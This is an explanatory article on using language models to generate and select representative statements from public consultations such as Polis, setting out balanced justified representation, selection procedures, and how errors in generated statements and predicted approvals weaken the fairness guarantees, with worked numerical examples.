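# Representation and welfare guarantees when statements are generated and approvals predicted imperfectly

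## The task, and what exact answers guarantee

Statement selection means condensing what many people have written about a question into a short list of statements that represents them fairly. In online consultations on Polis, an open-source platform popular with governments in Taiwan and elsewhere, participants write comments on a topic and mark whether they agree with other people's comments. Someone then has to summarize the comments for a council or ministry. Language models can now write statements that no participant submitted and predict how each participant would rate them. If a model did both without error, a simple procedure would provably leave no large group of like-minded people ignored. Real models make mistakes at both, so anyone who runs such a procedure needs to know what it guarantees when the model makes no errors and which steps depend on the model.

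In a month-long Polis conversation in 2025 about the future of Bowling Green, Kentucky, nearly 8,000 residents contributed about 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes, according to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026). The average participant cast roughly 125 votes and so voted on about 3% of the ideas. A Google tool then sorted the input into a report with 12 topics and 70 subtopics, which is still a lot to read for someone who wants the town's main positions on one page.

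Polis selects comments mainly by popularity, listing those with the most support among the participants who saw them. Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) point out in *Representation with Incomplete Votes* that this can exclude a large minority. If participants split 51 to 49 and each camp backs only its own comments, the list contains nothing from the smaller camp. Polis also clusters participants by opinion and looks for comments that set each cluster apart, but this procedure has no formal guarantee. Halpern and colleagues therefore treat the selection as a committee election, in which comments are the candidates, agreement is an approval vote and the short list is the elected committee. This lets them apply exact definitions of a fair committee from social choice theory, the mathematical study of voting.

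An election of this kind can still only choose among comments that somebody submitted. In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) dropped that restriction and made every well-formed, on-topic statement a candidate, because the statement that would best unite a group may be one that none of its members wrote. English has fewer than a million words, so even a cap of fifty words per statement allows something like 10³⁰⁰ sequences. Most of these are nonsense, but the remaining candidates are still far too numerous to list.

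The goal is a slate of several statements, which may contradict one another. In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) instead look for a single consensus statement that the whole population can live with. They note that a slate can treat minorities fairly even if none of its statements expresses common ground.

### Voters, utilities and the two queries

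The model has n voters, a universe of possible statements (finite or infinite) and a fixed slate size k. Each voter has a utility for every statement, including those nobody has written yet. Utility means how accurately and completely the statement captures the voter's whole view of the topic. Fish and colleagues measured it in their pilot survey on abortion policy with a seven-level rating from "very poorly" to "exceptionally". A voter approves a statement at level ℓ if their utility for it is at least ℓ, and the statement's support in a set of voters is the number of them who approve it at that level. A slate may contain the same statement twice, which makes sense if two large blocs think exactly alike.

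The procedure's only initial inputs are the set of voters and the number of statements to return. It gets all other information from two kinds of query.

An approval query, which Fish and colleagues call a discriminative query, takes one voter and one statement and returns the voter's utility for the statement. In practice, a language model reads what the voter has written and predicts the rating.

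A generative query asks for a new statement. In its original version, it takes a set S of voters and a number r, and returns the statement whose r-th highest utility within S is as large as possible. When r equals the size of S, the result is a lowest common denominator, chosen to maximize the utility of the least satisfied voter. When r is 1, the result suits one voter perfectly but may appeal to no one else. The useful values of r lie between these extremes.

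Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, reverse the question. They fix a level ℓ and a length limit, and ask for the statement within that limit that has the most support in S at that level. A statement's r-th highest utility reaches ℓ exactly when at least r voters approve it at ℓ. We can therefore answer the first question by asking the second at each level, starting at the top of the rating scale and moving down until some statement has at least r supporters. The version that counts supporters is easier to work with when answers are inexact, because the error can be measured as the number of supporters the generator missed. Either version works for the basic guarantee.

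### From justified representation to its balanced form

When a slate of k statements represents n voters, a group of n/k voters has a fair claim to one place, provided its members can agree on a statement to fill it. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) formalizes this idea for yes-or-no approvals. A committee of size k provides justified representation (JR) if every group of at least n/k voters who all approve some common candidate (here, a statement) includes at least one voter who approves a member of the committee. With 100 voters and five places, any 20 voters who agree on a candidate must include at least one who approves a committee member. In the 51-to-49 case, the list chosen purely by popularity fails this test when k is at least 3, because the group of 49 is then larger than n/k and none of its members approves anything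 on the list.

JR doesn't, however, require a slate to reflect how many voters hold each view. In an example from Boehmer and colleagues, nine voters hold opinion X and one holds the opposite, not-X. A statement that perfectly expresses either view takes up a tenth of the available length. A slate with one statement for X and one for not-X satisfies JR, because every voter approves something on it. But a reader who sees the two views at equal length would conclude that the town is evenly divided.

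The trouble is that one statement stands for nine people and the other for one. Fish and colleagues close the gap by limiting how many voters a statement may stand for. Their axiom, balanced justified representation (BJR), asks for a matching of voters to the statements on the slate in which each statement gets n/k voters, rounded up or down. The matching must leave no group of voters, possible statement α and level ℓ for which all of the following hold:

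- the group has at least n/k members;
- every member has utility at least ℓ for α;
- every member has utility below ℓ for the statement that the matching gives them.

In the example with nine voters who hold X and one who holds not-X, each statement fills a tenth of the slate, so n/k equals 1 and each statement can represent one voter. The two-statement slate therefore represents only two people. A slate with five places for X and five for not-X also fails, because four of the nine holders of X are assigned a statement they reject, and any one of those four is a group of size n/k with a valid complaint. Only a slate with nine places for X and one for not-X passes.

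If a slate satisfies BJR, then for any possible statement and any level, fewer than n/k voters approve that statement at that level while their own matched statement falls below it. Otherwise, those voters would be the group that the definition forbids. This bound is easier to use than the definition itself, and it shows that the guarantee is coarse on a short slate. With the same ten voters and only two statements, n/k rises to 5. A slate with one statement for X and one for not-X now passes, because even though the best matching leaves four holders of X with the wrong statement, that is fewer than five. A slate with two statements for X and none for not-X also passes, although it ignores the tenth voter entirely. With two places, BJR does not distinguish a 90–10 town from an evenly divided one, which matters when choosing the slate size.

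BJR matches each voter to one statement, whereas some axioms stronger than plain JR, such as extended justified representation, let large groups claim several. Those axioms add up a voter's utilities across the slate. Fish and colleagues give a case with two voters and two places on the slate. Each voter has a statement of their own that they rate 3 and the other rates 0, and both voters rate two bland statements 2. Adding up utilities favours the bland pair, since each voter gets 2 + 2 instead of 3 + 0. BJR allows only the two specific statements, which is what one wants from a summary meant to show what people think. BJR neither implies those other axioms nor follows from them, but it does imply JR.

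The second oddity is the common level ℓ. It may seem more natural to let a group object whenever some other statement would make every member better off, whatever level each starts from, but sometimes no slate can satisfy that condition. Fish and colleagues give an example with six voters in two trios and a slate of three statements. Each trio has its own statements α, β and γ. The first voter rates α at 2 and γ at 1, the second rates β at 2 and α at 1, the third rates γ at 2 and β at 1, and all other ratings are 0. One of the trios gets at most one statement, say α. Its second and third voters would then both gain from β, and two voters are enough to claim a place on the slate, so every slate leaves some pair with an objection. Under BJR this pair has no objection, because the second voter is already at level 1 and β would raise the third only to level 1, so there is no level that both are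 below now and would both reach with β.

### The procedure, run by hand

Fish and colleagues' procedure, which they label Process 1, builds the slate one statement at a time:

1. Ask the generative query for the statement with the greatest possible utility at rank n/k (rounded up) among the voters who remain.
2. Add this statement to the slate.
3. Use approval queries to find the n/k remaining voters who rate it highest, match them to it and remove them.
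4. Repeat with everyone else until the slate has k statements.

If n/k is not a whole number, some rounds remove one more voter than others. The procedure is based on Greedy Approval Voting, which Aziz and colleagues studied. In each round, that rule elects the candidate with the most approvals and then removes all the voters who approve of that candidate. The procedure here removes only n/k of them, which keeps the matching balanced.

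Take ten voters and a slate of two, so that n/k is 5. A town is deciding what to do with a disused rail yard. To make the run easy to check, let the universe hold only three statements, with utilities from 1 to 5:

| Voters | A: build flats | B: make it a park | C: flats around a small park |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1 | 5 | 3 |

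In the first round all ten voters are present, and the query compares the statements by their fifth-highest utility, which is 4 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. A goes on the slate, and voters 1 to 5, who rate it highest, are removed. Only five voters remain, 6 to 10, so the fifth-highest utility is now the lowest in the group, which is 1 for A, 2 for B and 3 for C. C takes the second place, and the run ends with the slate {A, C}.

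The slate satisfies BJR, even though the four voters who wanted a park rate B at 5 and get a statement they rate at only 3. A claim needs five voters, and voter 6 would not join them at any level above 2. The slate {B, C} could give every voter a statement they rate at 3 or more, but it fails BJR because voters 1 to 5 all rate A at 4 or more and none of them rates B or C above 3.

The slate {A, B} also passes. If voters 1 to 5 are matched to A and the rest to B, only voter 6 is poorly served, and the utilities of the matched statements add up to 46, compared with 39 for the slate that the procedure found. Representation means that no sizeable group is ignored, whereas welfare is the total or average utility that voters get, so a slate can fully satisfy representation and still provide less welfare than another slate would. The two goals can also conflict. For yes-or-no approvals, *The Price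 of Justified Representation* (2021) shows that requiring JR can greatly reduce welfare in the worst case, though the reduction was often small in its experiments.

The procedure needs few queries. The rail-yard run took two generative queries and fifteen approval queries, ten in the first round and five in the second. With 100 voters and five statements, it would take five generative queries and 300 approval queries, assuming each generative query returns the best statement in a single call.

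### Why no large group can complain

The short proof that Process 1 always satisfies BJR follows the pattern of Aziz and colleagues' proof for Greedy Approval Voting and depends on one voter.

We match each voter to the statement chosen in the round that removes them. Each round removes n/k voters, up to rounding, so this matching is balanced. Now suppose a group G of at least n/k voters all rate a statement α at ℓ or higher, and someone objects that they all rate their matched statements below ℓ.

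All voters have left by the end of the run, so there was a first round in which a member of G left. Call this voter g and the statement added in that round w. All of G was still present when the round began, so at least n/k of the voters present rated α at ℓ or higher, and α's utility at rank n/k was at least ℓ. The generative query chose w because it had the highest utility at rank n/k, so that utility is also at least ℓ. Since g left in this round, g was among the n/k voters who rate w highest. Therefore g's utility for w is at least ℓ, which contradicts the claim that everyone in G ended up below ℓ.

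The argument holds for any statement α, whether a participant submitted it, the generator considered and dropped it, or no one will ever write it. It requires only that the generative query, in the round when g left, returned a statement at least as good as every statement in the universe, including α. The guarantee therefore covers all possible statements, while a committee election among submitted comments can only guarantee that no other submitted comment would have served a group better.

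The proof directly covers only g. The other members of G may leave later with worse statements, but fewer than n/k of them can end up below ℓ, because n/k or more would form a group to which the same proof applies.

The first step of the procedure requires the generative query to take in the views of all remaining voters at once, but a language model can read only a limited amount of text. This limit matters even if every answer is perfect. Fish and colleagues prove that if each query covers fewer voters than a threshold just under n/k, no procedure can guarantee even plain JR, however many queries it makes. With 100 voters and five statements, a limit of 16 voters per query is too low. For any 16 voters there might be a niche statement that pleases exactly those 16, and a generator given only their views has no basis for choosing a statement that would please all 100 instead. Five niche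 statements serve at most 80 voters, which leaves 20 with a valid complaint. Raising the limit to n/8 does not restore the guarantee in general, unless the number of queries grows exponentially.

These impossibility proofs rely on contrived populations with a niche statement for every subset of voters. Real opinions have more structure, and if that structure is simple enough, a generator that reads only a random sample of voters is enough with high probability. The required sample size does not depend on n, but it grows with the fourth power of the slate size. For five statements that is 625 before any constant factors, so the result is useful for a national consultation but of little use for a survey of a few hundred people.

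The proof relies on exact answers in two places. The comparison between w and α requires a generator that never misses the best statement, and the step from w's ranking to g's utility requires approval queries that put the right voters at the top. The first requirement is much harder to meet. Chooi and colleagues, whose method only draws statements at random from a fixed distribution, describe queries that must return an optimal statement as much harder to implement. If the generator returns a statement weaker than α, the first inequality can fail for a group of any size. If an approval query overestimates how much a voter likes w, the procedure assigns that voter a statement they do not care for, removes them early, and never reconsiders them.

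## Writing the errors down as parameters

Boehmer and colleagues assign a parameter to each of four kinds of error in the answers and prove a weaker guarantee that depends on these parameters. They also let statements differ in length, which changes how large a group must be before it deserves a place on the slate.

### Lengths and budgets

The user sets a budget B, the maximum total number of words on the slate, instead of fixing the number of statements k. The slate can consist of a few long statements or many short ones, depending on how opinions divide. Boehmer and colleagues describe the aim in their conference slides as giving x% of users control over roughly x% of the words.

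Each of the n voters controls B/n words, so a statement of c words needs the support of c·n/B voters, rounded up. One of the paper's test cases has 41 participants from the Bowling Green consultation and a budget of 164 words, so each person controls four words and a 20-word statement needs five supporters. Another has 80 patient reviews of a contraceptive pill and a budget of 160 words, so a 20-word statement needs ten. One slate for these reviews ends with the one-word statement "Disappointing.", which used up a single reviewer's share. If every statement costs 1 and B equals k, a statement needs n/k voters, as before.

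### Errors in predicted approval

An approval query is β-accurate if, for every voter and every possible statement, its answer is within β rating levels of the voter's true utility. A query with β = 0 is exact. With β = 1, a predicted rating of 5 means the true rating is 4, 5 or 6.

Even β = 1 can change who gets matched to a statement. In the rail-yard town, voter 5 rates the flats at 4 and voter 6 rates them at 3. A predictor with β = 1 may return 3 for voter 5 and 4 for voter 6. The first round would then match voter 6 to the flats and leave voter 5, who likes them more, for the second round.

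A value of β means little without the rating scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, a predictor that ignores the voter and always answers 4 is never off by more than three levels, so it achieves β = 3 with no knowledge of anyone's opinions. β also depends on how the levels are numbered, because it measures distances. Numbering the same seven levels 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 13 doubles this predictor's β to 6. With exact answers the numbering made no difference because, as Fish and colleagues point out, their procedure uses only the order of the ratings.

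### Errors in generated statements

The generative query takes a set S of voters, a level ℓ and a length limit of x words. Boehmer and colleagues call it (γ, δ, μ)-accurate if the statement it returns has at most x words and satisfies

support in S at level ℓ − δ ≥ γ × (best support in S at level ℓ among all statements of at most ⌈μx⌉ words),

where ⌈μx⌉ is μx rounded up. This has to hold for every set S, every level ℓ and every limit x up to the budget. Here γ is the share of the best possible support that the statement reaches, δ is the number of rating levels by which it may fall short, and μ is the share of the length limit that the generator really searches. Exact queries have γ = 1, δ = 0 and μ = 1.

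Suppose that S contains 100 voters, and that the best statement of up to 20 words would have 50 supporters at level 6. Let γ = 0.8, δ = 1 and μ = 0.8. Since 0.8 × 20 = 16, the definition compares the answer to a query with a 20-word limit only with statements of up to 16 words. If the best of those has 30 supporters at level 6, the query may return any statement of up to 20 words with at least 0.8 × 30 = 24 supporters at level 5. The definition doesn't guarantee 0.8 × 50 = 40 supporters, because the statement with 50 supporters is longer than 16 words.

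To include the 20-word statement in the comparison, we have to set the word limit above 20. With a limit of 25, the benchmark is the best statement of up to 20 words, because 0.8 × 25 = 20. A limit of 24 would also work, because 0.8 × 24 = 19.2, which is rounded up to 20. With the limit of 25, the answer must have at least 40 supporters at level 5, but it may be up to 25 words long.

Those 40 people may all rate the returned statement at exactly 5, so that it has no supporters at level 6. They could also all come from the other half of S, rather than from the 50 who would have liked the best statement, since the definition counts supporters without regard to who they are. An accurate generative query therefore guarantees only that enough people in S like the returned statement, not that any particular group does.

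γ and δ also trade off against each other. Take an answer with 40 supporters at level 5 but only 10 at level 6, when the best statement would have 50 at level 6. If we allow a shortfall of one level, the answer reaches 80% of the best support; if we allow none, it reaches 20%. One generator can thus satisfy the definition with several sets of values, and quoting its γ without its δ says very little.

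Boehmer and colleagues introduced the parameter μ after noticing that GPT-4o, the OpenAI model they used for their queries, often wrote fewer words than the limit allowed. They took this as a sign that the model was in effect searching only among shorter statements, and so could be expected to find the best statement only within some tighter limit. This is a guess about the model's inner workings, and an answer may also be short because the best statement is short.

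A separate parameter for length is still useful, because a statement that is a few words shorter can have far fewer supporters. Suppose the best 20-word statement has 50 supporters, the best 16-word statement has 5, and the generator finds the 16-word one. Without μ, we would have to record this as γ = 0.1, which would make the generator look useless. With μ = 0.8, γ can be 1, and we can fix the problem by asking for a longer statement. However, a longer statement needs more supporters. With 100 voters and a 100-word budget, a statement that is actually 25 words long needs 25 supporters, five more than a 20-word statement.

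### A weaker form of balanced justified representation

Because the answers are inexact, the guarantee must also allow for some error. Boehmer and colleagues adapt BJR to statement lengths, call the result cBJR (the c stands for cost), and add two error parameters, b and d. The first is a number of rating levels (at least 0), and the second is a factor (at least 1) that multiplies group sizes.

A slate satisfies (b, d)-cBJR if we can match every voter to one of its statements in a balanced way. Balanced now means that a statement of c words gets c·n/B voters, rounded up or down, so a statement twice as long stands for about twice as many people. The matching must leave no group of voters, possible statement α and level ℓ for which all of the following hold:

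- **The group has at least d × ⌈c(α)·n/B⌉ members, where c(α) is the length of α.** In plain words, the group is d times as large as it would need to be to pay for α out of its own share of the words.
- **Every member has utility at least ℓ for α.** They agree on a statement that would serve them all at that level.
- **Every member has utility below ℓ − b for their matched statement.** Each of them ends up more than b levels short of what they agreed on.

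With b = 0 and d = 1 this is exact cBJR, and with statements of equal cost it is the BJR of the previous section.

Suppose 100 voters have a budget of 100 words, and some of them would rate a particular 20-word statement at 6. Under exact cBJR, 20 of those voters have a valid complaint if they all rate their matched statements below 6. Under (2, 1.5)-cBJR, it takes 30 of them, and they must all rate their matched statements below 4. A group of 29 has no valid complaint even if every member rates their matched statement at 1. So under (2, 1.5)-cBJR, at most 29 voters can rate any given 20-word statement at 6 or more while rating their own matched statement below 4.

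The guarantee means little when b or d is large. No rating is below 1, so on a seven-level scale no complaint can succeed if b = 6, and if b = 3 the only complaints that can succeed are about statements the group rates at 5 or higher. A large d rules out complaints about long statements. With d = 1.5 in the same town, a group would need more than 100 members to object on behalf of a 67-word statement, and there are only 100 voters. Before relying on particular values of b and d, it helps to check which complaints could still succeed on the actual scale and budget.

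Measuring statements by length also gives a large group more ways to object. Forty of the 100 voters can object on behalf of one 40-word statement that covers several of their concerns. Boehmer and colleagues prove that exact cBJR implies a version of extended justified representation, the stronger axiom that adds up utilities across the slate. Their proof assumes that any two statements can be joined into one that is no longer than the two together and gives each voter at least the sum of their utilities for the two. That can't hold on a fixed rating scale, because repeatedly joining statements would eventually push ratings past the top level. The implication therefore needs utilities with no upper limit, which a survey with seven answer options doesn't provide.

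### Why an average error is not enough

All four parameters describe the worst case, so a good average isn't enough to establish them. β has to hold for every voter and every statement anyone could write, and γ, δ and μ have to hold for every set of voters, every level and every length limit.

In Fish and colleagues' pilot, 500 predicted ratings on a seven-level scale missed the true ones by 0.93 levels on average. This doesn't establish that β ≈ 1, because the same average allows 77 of the predictions to be wrong by six levels if the rest are right. The actual errors were less erratic, since predictions generally rose with the true ratings, but that can't be inferred from the average alone. The 500 predictions also concerned only five example statements, whereas β has to hold for the statements that the procedure will generate.

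Those statements are likely to be harder cases, because the procedure selects them for high predicted support. Statements the predictor overrates have a better chance of winning than those it underrates, so errors that cancel out over a random sample of statements may not cancel out among the winners.

Averages can be just as misleading for the generator. A generator that returns the best possible statement nine times out of ten, and a statement nobody supports on the tenth, reaches 90% of the best support on average but has γ = 0. If the failure comes in the round when a minority could have received its statement, that minority may not get one.

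If the errors were random and independent, they would be easier to handle, because we could ask each question many times and take the majority answer. *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* (2026) analyses this case for a related problem, in which a procedure asks people whether they would accept a proposed lottery over several options. Suppose the procedure asks L yes-or-no questions and each answer is wrong with probability ν, below 1/2. If it repeats each question 2 ln(L/p)/(1 − 2ν)² times, rounded up to an odd number, all L majority answers are correct with probability at least 1 − p. For 300 questions, ν = 0.2 and p = 0.05, this requires asking each question 49 times, for a total of 14,700 answers.

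The result doesn't cover answers that are arbitrary, strategic, or correlated near the boundary between yes and no. This is a serious gap for language models. Boehmer and colleagues warn that models may favour or disfavour certain viewpoints, including by mispredicting what people think. If a model underestimates how much religious voters would like some compromise, it will probably make the same error each time it is asked.

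The four parameters cover this kind of bias because they assume no probability distribution. Even if a predictor errs in the same direction for every member of a group, the guarantee for its β holds as long as no error exceeds β. The drawback is that very different predictors can have the same β and therefore the same guarantee. In their simulations, Boehmer and colleagues model a predictor with β = 3 in two ways. In one, the error is a random whole number from −3 to 3, so its size averages about 1.7 levels. In the other, every prediction is off by exactly three levels, up or down.

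Typical results can also be far better than the worst case. Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries*, prove that a deterministic procedure that consults only 120 of 500 people can leave 380 more of them dissatisfied than necessary. In their simulations on randomly generated populations, choosing a lottery from the answers of 120 people picked at random left fewer than 10 extra people dissatisfied on average. The extreme loss appeared only in the population they had built to produce it. Likewise, a slate with a weak worst-case guarantee may still be good, but the guarantee can't be used as evidence that it is.

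An organiser can run the main procedure that Boehmer and colleagues analyse without measuring any of these values. They appear only in the proof, and the guarantee depends on the actual errors. The exception is a refined version for statements of equal length, which uses γ to set how many supporters a statement needs to join the slate and μ to set the length limit in its generative queries. But to tell the council which b and d the slate satisfies, the organiser needs upper limits on β and δ and lower limits on γ and μ. Fish and colleagues note that there is no ground truth for the generator, because nobody can compute the best of all possible statements.

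## Running the procedure with imperfect queries and working out its guarantee

Process 1 accepts whatever statement the generator returns and removes n/k voters for it, so a poor statement permanently takes up a place on the slate. Algorithm 1, the main procedure of Boehmer and colleagues, accepts a statement only if the approval queries find enough voters who are likely to approve it. Otherwise, it drops the statement and tries again, which wastes only some computation.

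### The procedure step by step

The procedure keeps track of the set S of voters who have no statement yet, the words left in the budget, and a required level m. It also works through a list of length limits. A run goes as follows:

1. Set m to the top of the rating scale and take the first length limit on the list, x.
2. If x is more than the words left in the budget, go on to the next limit.
3. Send one or more generative queries for the voters in S with limit x, and collect the answers as candidates.
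4. For each candidate, use approval queries to find its approvers, meaning the voters in S whose predicted utility is at least m. Keep the candidate with the most approvers.
5. If this candidate is c words long, it needs c·n/B approvers, rounded up. If it has them, put it on the slate. Match it to that many of its approvers, starting with the highest predictions, remove them from S, and return to step 2 with the same limit.
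6. If it has too few, drop it and go on to the next limit. After the last limit, lower m by one and start the list again.

The run ends when S is empty or when m = 1 is finished. The number of approvers required in step 5 depends on the candidate's actual length, so a candidate well under the length limit needs fewer.

In the rail-yard town, with exact answers and a slate of two statements of equal cost, a statement needs five approvers. At m = 5, the flats statement and the park statement have four approvers each, so the procedure adds nothing. At m = 4, voter 5 also counts as an approver of the flats, so the procedure adds that statement to the slate and removes voters 1 to 5. At m = 3, the park still has only four approvers, but all five remaining voters approve of flats around a small park, so the procedure adds that statement second. The slate is the same as under Process 1, but the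 run took four generative queries instead of two.

Every statement of c words removes at least c·n/B voters, so the remaining voters' shares of the words always fit into the remaining budget. A group that is still in S therefore still qualifies for any statement it qualified for at the start. Every voter also ends up with a match, because at m = 1, the lowest rating, every voter approves everything, and even a single voter qualifies for a statement up to the length of their own share.

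The second fact requires that predictions stay on the scale and that the budget has at least one word per voter. With more voters than words, a few voters may be left unmatched at the end, not enough to be entitled to a single word. An organiser can match them to any statement without affecting the proofs below, though the matching becomes slightly uneven.

The order in which an implementation tries the length limits can cause the search to end too early. In their conference slides, Boehmer and colleagues start with the longest statements, but the pseudocode in their paper stops going through the limits at the first one that exceeds the remaining budget. With the longest limit first, the search at each level would end as soon as the slate held one statement. Step 2 avoids this by skipping limits that no longer fit, and the proofs then hold for either order.

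The procedure still requires choosing which length limits to put on the list and which levels to use in the generative queries. Boehmer and colleagues analyse two combinations of these choices.

The fast version tries only the length limits set by one voter's word budget, two voters' combined budgets, and so on. With four words per person, statements of 17 and 20 words both need five approvers, so a search up to 20 words covers both. For each limit, the fast version sends a single generative query for the statement with the most support at level m.

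The complex version tries every length limit from one word to the whole budget. For each limit, it sends a separate query for every level from m to the top of the scale.

### How the fast version can collapse

With exact answers, the additional levels are redundant because the procedure has already queried them on its way down. But a predictor with β = 1 can make the fast version fail completely.

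Suppose all 100 voters in a town rate every statement the same way, and for each level from 1 to 7 there is a short statement they rate at that level. The generator is exact. The predictor rates every statement one level too low, but never below 1.

At m = 7, the generator returns the statement that everyone rates 7. The predictor returns 6 for all 100 voters, so the statement has no approvers and the procedure drops it. At m = 6, the query is for the statement with the most support at level 6. The statements rated 7 and 6 now tie with 100 supporters each, so an exact generator may return either. If it returns the one rated 6, the predictor returns 5 for everyone, and the procedure drops this statement too.

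The same can happen at every level down to 2. At m = 1 the generator may return the statement that everyone rates at 1, and the procedure accepts it because no prediction is below 1. All 100 voters then give the chosen statement the worst possible rating, although every answer was within its stated error and the first candidate would have suited everyone perfectly.

The fast version fails here because it generates statements for the same level at which it counts approvers, so a statement that only just reaches that level has no margin for a misprediction. The complex version provides a margin because at m = 6 it also sends the query for level 7, which returns the statement that everyone rates at 7. The predictor returns 6 for all 100 voters, which is enough at m = 6, so the procedure accepts the statement.

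An error in the generator's levels has the same effect. If δ = 1, the query for level 7 may return a statement that everyone rates at 6, in which case even an exact predictor finds no approvers at level 7. The fast version can again fall to 1.

### The bound when only γ is off

The fast version does have a guarantee when approval queries are exact and generative queries are (γ, 0, 1)-accurate, meaning that the generator's only fault is finding too few supporters. Theorem 3.1 of Boehmer and colleagues shows that the slate then satisfies (0, 1/γ)-cBJR. A group must be 1/γ times as large as before to have a claim, but the guarantee loses no rating levels.

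The proof again relies on the first member of a group to be removed. We match each voter to the statement for which the procedure removed them. Let α be any possible statement, and let t be the number of voters needed to pay for α. Suppose every voter in a group G of at least t/γ voters rates α at ℓ or higher, and let g be the first of them to be removed.

Because predictions are exact, if g leaves while m is ℓ or higher, then g rates their own statement at ℓ or higher, and G has no valid complaint. G can have a valid complaint only if all its members are still waiting when the procedure has finished with m = ℓ.

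While m was at ℓ, the procedure tried the limit x, which is the length of the longest statement that t voters can pay for. It moved on from x only after an attempt that added nothing. But with all of G present, that attempt must have gone as follows:

- The limit x still fitted into the budget, because G had not spent any of its share.
- α was within the limit and had at least t/γ supporters in S at level ℓ.
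- The generator returned a statement with at least γ × t/γ = t supporters at level ℓ.
- The exact predictor found all of these supporters.
- The statement was at most x words long, so t approvers were enough to pay for it.

The procedure would therefore have added a statement, which contradicts the assumption that the attempt added nothing. So g must have left while m was ℓ or higher.

With γ = 1, this proves that the fast version satisfies exact cBJR. Unlike the proof for Process 1, it does not use the rule that the voters with the highest ratings leave first. The guarantee holds whichever t approvers leave, since each of them rates the statement at m or higher. The rule still makes for better matches.

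### The bound with all four errors

Theorem 3.2 covers the complex version. If approval queries are β-accurate and generative queries are (γ, δ, μ)-accurate, the slate satisfies

(2β + δ, 1/(γμ))-cBJR.

To violate the guarantee, a group must be 1/(γμ) times as large as under exact cBJR, and every member must rate their assigned statement more than 2β + δ levels below the one the group agrees on.

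As before, let α require t voters, but now let G have at least t/(γμ) members who rate α at ℓ or higher. We want to show that the first member g to leave S has a statement that g truly rates at ℓ − δ − 2β or higher. The proof depends on the attempt where m has dropped to ℓ − δ − β and the length limit x is the length of α divided by μ, rounded down. Suppose all of G is still in S at that point.

With this limit, the range that the generator really searches just includes α.

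The complex version sends a query for every level from m upwards, including ℓ. At level ℓ, α has at least t/(γμ) supporters in S. The generator may find only a share γ of the best possible support and may fall short of the level by δ, so its answer has at least t/μ supporters at level ℓ − δ.

The predictor may underrate the answer by up to β for each of these supporters. Their predicted utility is still at least ℓ − δ − β, which equals m, so the procedure counts all of them as approvers.

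The answer may be longer than α, but by a factor of at most 1/μ, so t/μ approvers are enough to cover its length. The procedure therefore adds a statement, and keeps adding statements at this limit while all of G is present. Each addition shrinks S, so a member of G must eventually leave. Hence g leaves while m is at least ℓ − δ − β.

Finally, the procedure counted g as an approver of w, the statement for which g leaves, because g's predicted utility for w was at least m. If the predictor overestimated this utility by β, g's true utility may be as low as m − β, which brings the total shortfall to δ + 2β.

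β counts twice because the predictor can do damage at two different points. It can underrate a good statement, which delays the statement until m has dropped by β. It can also overrate a statement for a particular voter, who then leaves with something β levels worse than the prediction. δ counts once because the generator's error in levels affects only which statement it returns, and has no part in deciding who leaves with it.

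Underestimates and overestimates enter the proof separately, which makes the bound tighter for some predictors. If predictions are at most β₁ too low and at most β₂ too high, the same steps give a shortfall of β₁ + β₂ + δ. A predictor that may be two levels too low but is never too high has β = 2, but it adds two levels to the shortfall instead of four. A predictor that is always one level too low, like the one that made the fast version fail, adds nothing to the complex version's shortfall except near the bottom of the scale. The shortfall depends on the range between the lowest and highest errors, so an organiser who knows this range can state a stronger guarantee than one who knows only the size of the largest error.

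### A 20-word statement in a town of 100

Suppose 100 voters rate statements from 1 to 7, the budget is 100 words, γ = μ = 0.8 and β = δ = 1. Under exact cBJR, a group needs 20 members to claim a 20-word statement. With imperfect queries, this minimum is multiplied by 1/(0.8 × 0.8) = 1.5625, which gives 31.25, so the group needs 32 members. The tolerated shortfall is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 rating levels.

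So at most 31 people can rate a given 20-word statement at 6 or higher while rating their own matched statement below 3.

With these numbers, when m has fallen to 4, the procedure sends a query for level 6 with a limit of 25 words. The best statement of up to 20 words has at least 32 supporters at level 6, so the answer has at least 0.8 × 32 = 25.6, and therefore at least 26, supporters at level 5. The predictor may place all of them at 4, which is enough because m is 4. An answer of 25 words needs 25 approvers, so the procedure accepts it. Anyone who leaves with a predicted rating of 4 may have a true rating of 3, which is three levels below 6.

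Each error on its own would have cost less:

| Errors | Voters needed for a 20-word statement | Tolerated shortfall in levels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 0 |
| γ = 0.8 only | 25 | 0 |
| μ = 0.8 only | 25 | 0 |
| δ = 1 only | 20 | 1 |
| β = 1 only | 20 | 2 |
| All four | 32 | 3 |

Errors in support and length multiply, while errors in ratings add up. An organiser who could remove only one of the four errors would gain the most levels by improving the predictor. Removing the error in support or length would reduce the required group size to 25 but leave the shortfall at three levels.

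The figure of 32 is slightly higher than necessary, because the proof also works for a group of 31. In that case, the generator's answer has at least 0.8 × 31 = 24.8 supporters, which means at least 25 people, enough to cover 25 words. With a group of 30, the answer may have only 24 supporters, and the proof fails.

### When the bound rules nothing out

On a scale with r levels, no complaint can succeed once the tolerated shortfall, 2β + δ, reaches r − 1. Every slate then satisfies the axiom as far as ratings go, even one chosen without regard to the voters.

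With seven levels, the threshold is 6. The shortfall reaches it when β = 3, even with a perfect generator, and when β = δ = 2. The predictor from the previous section that answers 4 for everyone has β = 3, so the bound rightly gives no guarantee for it. With five levels and β = δ = 1, the shortfall is 3, just below the threshold of 4, so a complaint can succeed only if it comes from voters who rate a statement at 5 and their own at 1.

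Yes-or-no approval is the extreme case because it has only two levels, so the threshold is 1. A single wrong prediction, for one voter and one statement, makes β equal to 1, and the theorem then guarantees nothing, even if the predictor is right about everyone else. For yes-or-no approvals, the number of mispredicted voters is a more useful measure than the size of the largest error.

The other limit is group size. A complaint about a c-word statement would need more than n voters when γμ is smaller than c/B, the statement's share of the budget. In the town of 100, γμ is 0.64, so the bound covers statements of up to 64 words. For a 20-word statement, the bound guarantees nothing when γμ falls below 0.2. If γ = μ = 0.4, for example, γμ is 0.16, and a complaint would need 125 people.

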